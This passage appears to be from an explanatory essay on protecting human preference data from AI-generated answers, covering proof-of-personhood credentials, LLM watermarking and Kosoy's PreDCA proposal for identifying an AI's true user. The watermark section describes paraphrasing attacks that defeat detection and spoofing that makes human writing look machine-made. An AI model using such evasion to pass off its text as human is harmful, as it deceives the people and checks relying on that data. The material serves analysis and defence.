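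A credential therefore makes each fake more expensive but doesn't rule it out, so proof of personhood is much better at stopping large numbers of fakes than at protecting close contests. Suppose renting a credential for a single survey costs $20. Credentials for the 52 fakes that would have changed the leader in any of the polls Westwood studied would cost $1,040, compared with $2.60 for the language model alone. Anyone serious about misleading the public about an election could still afford that. The 20,000 rigged votes in Min and colleagues' leaderboard simulation would cost $400,000 if each credential allowed only one vote.

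The cost of obtaining credentials through coercion is harder to estimate. An employer, a relative or a criminal gang could force people to get credentials and then take control of their phones. Each credential would be valid, and the issuer would have verified a real, distinct person. The company could ask for a new face check now and then, but someone under threat would pass it.

The issuer is a weak point as well. A dishonest or hacked issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the privacy that protects Maria would make those credentials harder to trace. Accepting several issuers reduces the dependence on any one of them, but if five issuers each know only about their own credentials, one person can hold five and be counted five times.

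Requiring strict proof of origin also excludes genuine people. World made its app available in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users still have to visit an Orb, its eye-scanning device, to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Some people live far from an Orb, and others don't want a company to scan their eyes. Device checks exclude people with old phones, and panels miss people who never answer invitations.

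Counting only people who have a credential can distort the estimate of human preferences in the same way as a biased detector. If A's supporters are less likely than B's to have a credential, B can win among verified people even when most people prefer A.

None of these proofs establishes where the answer itself came from. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, the workers who pasted in ChatGPT's output were real people with genuine accounts, so a credential would have let all of them through. Checking the device wouldn't help either, because someone can read a chatbot's answer on one screen and type it on another. Supervising people in a room would prevent most of this, but few companies would pay to do so for more than a small trusted set.

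Credentials may even make it more acceptable to delegate tasks to AI agents. World has outlined possible checks for agents that act on a person's behalf, and Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes agent verification as part of World's offer to banks. A shop may only need to know that the agent placing an order acts for a real customer. If the same agent fills in a preference survey, the credential will correctly show that a person sent the agent, but the answers will still be the agent's.

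### Marking what the machine wrote

Instead of certifying people, AI companies could mark the output of their models. A common kind of watermark uses a secret rule to divide the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, based on the previous word. The model then chooses green words more often. Readers don't notice, but a detector that has the rule can count the green words. The watermark is designed to raise the TV between machine text and human text, which raises the ceiling.

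Sadasivan and colleagues showed that attackers can make watermarked text harder to detect by paraphrasing it. They had another model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens up to five times each. The share the detector caught, at a 1% false positive rate, fell from 99.3% to 9.7%, and the text got only slightly worse.

Human writing can also carry the watermark. The researchers queried a watermarked model a million times and worked out its green lists for 181 common words. They then built a tool that helps a person write sentences full of green words. The detector's AUC on such text fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it nearly always scored the human writing as more machine-like than the machine's. A watermark is therefore weak evidence that a rater submitted machine text if somebody might want to discredit that rater.

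Watermarks work best for catching people who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged, and only if that chatbot watermarks its text. An attacker can pick a model that doesn't. A choice between A and B with no written text also has almost no room for a watermark's hidden pattern.

### Finding the user without an authority

All of these proofs depend on a company or institution to vouch for people. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of agents, has proposed a way for an AI system to work out for itself whose preferences it should follow. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) summarises the proposal, whose name stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". PreDCA is a theoretical proposal for very advanced AI, and nobody could run it on today's preference data, but it would identify whose preferences to follow by how they are connected to the system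 rather than by how they behave.

The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe it is in. For each one it would:

1. Work out which programs are running in that universe. A human mind counts as a program here.
2. Decide which of those programs are agents, meaning that they pursue goals, and estimate what each one wants.
3. Find its own precursors, the agents that could have acted in such a way that the AI never existed.
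4. Classify the precursors, and discard the hypothesis if any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
5. Act on the combined goals of the human precursors.

The AI might come to believe that it is inside a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation is the "user" it should obey. The fourth step is meant to prevent this by discarding hypotheses with such a precursor.

A later refinement distinguishes the actual user from everyone else who helped bring the AI about. It measures how much each agent's observations would reveal about the AI's actions if the AI briefly acted at random. The person reading the screen sees every symbol, so their observations would reveal almost everything. The AI's inputs should also depend closely on what that person does.

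On this view, a program that imitates a user's every click is still not the user. It isn't a precursor if the AI would have existed whatever the program did. Opening 40 accounts wouldn't make one person count as 40, because the AI would look for the mind behind the accounts and find only one.

Estimating what a precursor wants raises an older problem. The proposal gives a goal a higher score the less likely random behaviour is to achieve it as well as the agent does, then subtracts the length of the goal's description in bits. Suppose a person follows some goal in 90% of their two-option choices. In a simplified version of the calculation, each choice adds about 0.53 bits to that goal's score, but a full bit to the score of the rival goal "do exactly what this person would do".

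The rival goal has a far longer description because it has to include a model of the person. But that length is fixed, so after observing enough choices the AI would favour the rival goal and conclude that people want every mistake they make. This is one of the empty explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed. It isn't clear whether the full theory avoids it.

Soto also argues in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that the first step doesn't really find which programs are running. For example, one program might search for a proof that a set of axioms is consistent, while another searches for a proof that it contradicts itself. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only one of them also contains information about the other's result. The method can't distinguish having that information from running the program, so it might detect an agent that doesn't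 exist.

The theory also leaves the number of copies of a program undefined. This might help against a thousand identical bots, because they would not count a thousand times. But an attacker could make each bot slightly different. Many people would also care how many copies of a mind exist, for example if that mind were suffering.

PreDCA depends on a mathematical theory that Kosoy helped develop, and this creates a related problem. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the post that sets out the theory, identifies its conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection to it. Under the theory's "monotonicity principle", an AI can value the running of a program but can never prefer that it not run. People plainly do prefer that some programs not run, and every solution known at the time of the post's discussion required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

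The classification step has no worked-out method. Soto doubts that a model of human psychology would be precise enough, because the AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses, and some of the impostors in that range could resemble humans very closely. The AI would also have to recognise people from how their minds compute, without using facts about their bodies. This step therefore still requires a detector that separates people from imitations, and the imitators would be far more capable.

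Work in this direction continues. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an unsuccessful funding proposal for a third researcher in Kosoy's group, lists a protocol called Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for analysis using the theory.
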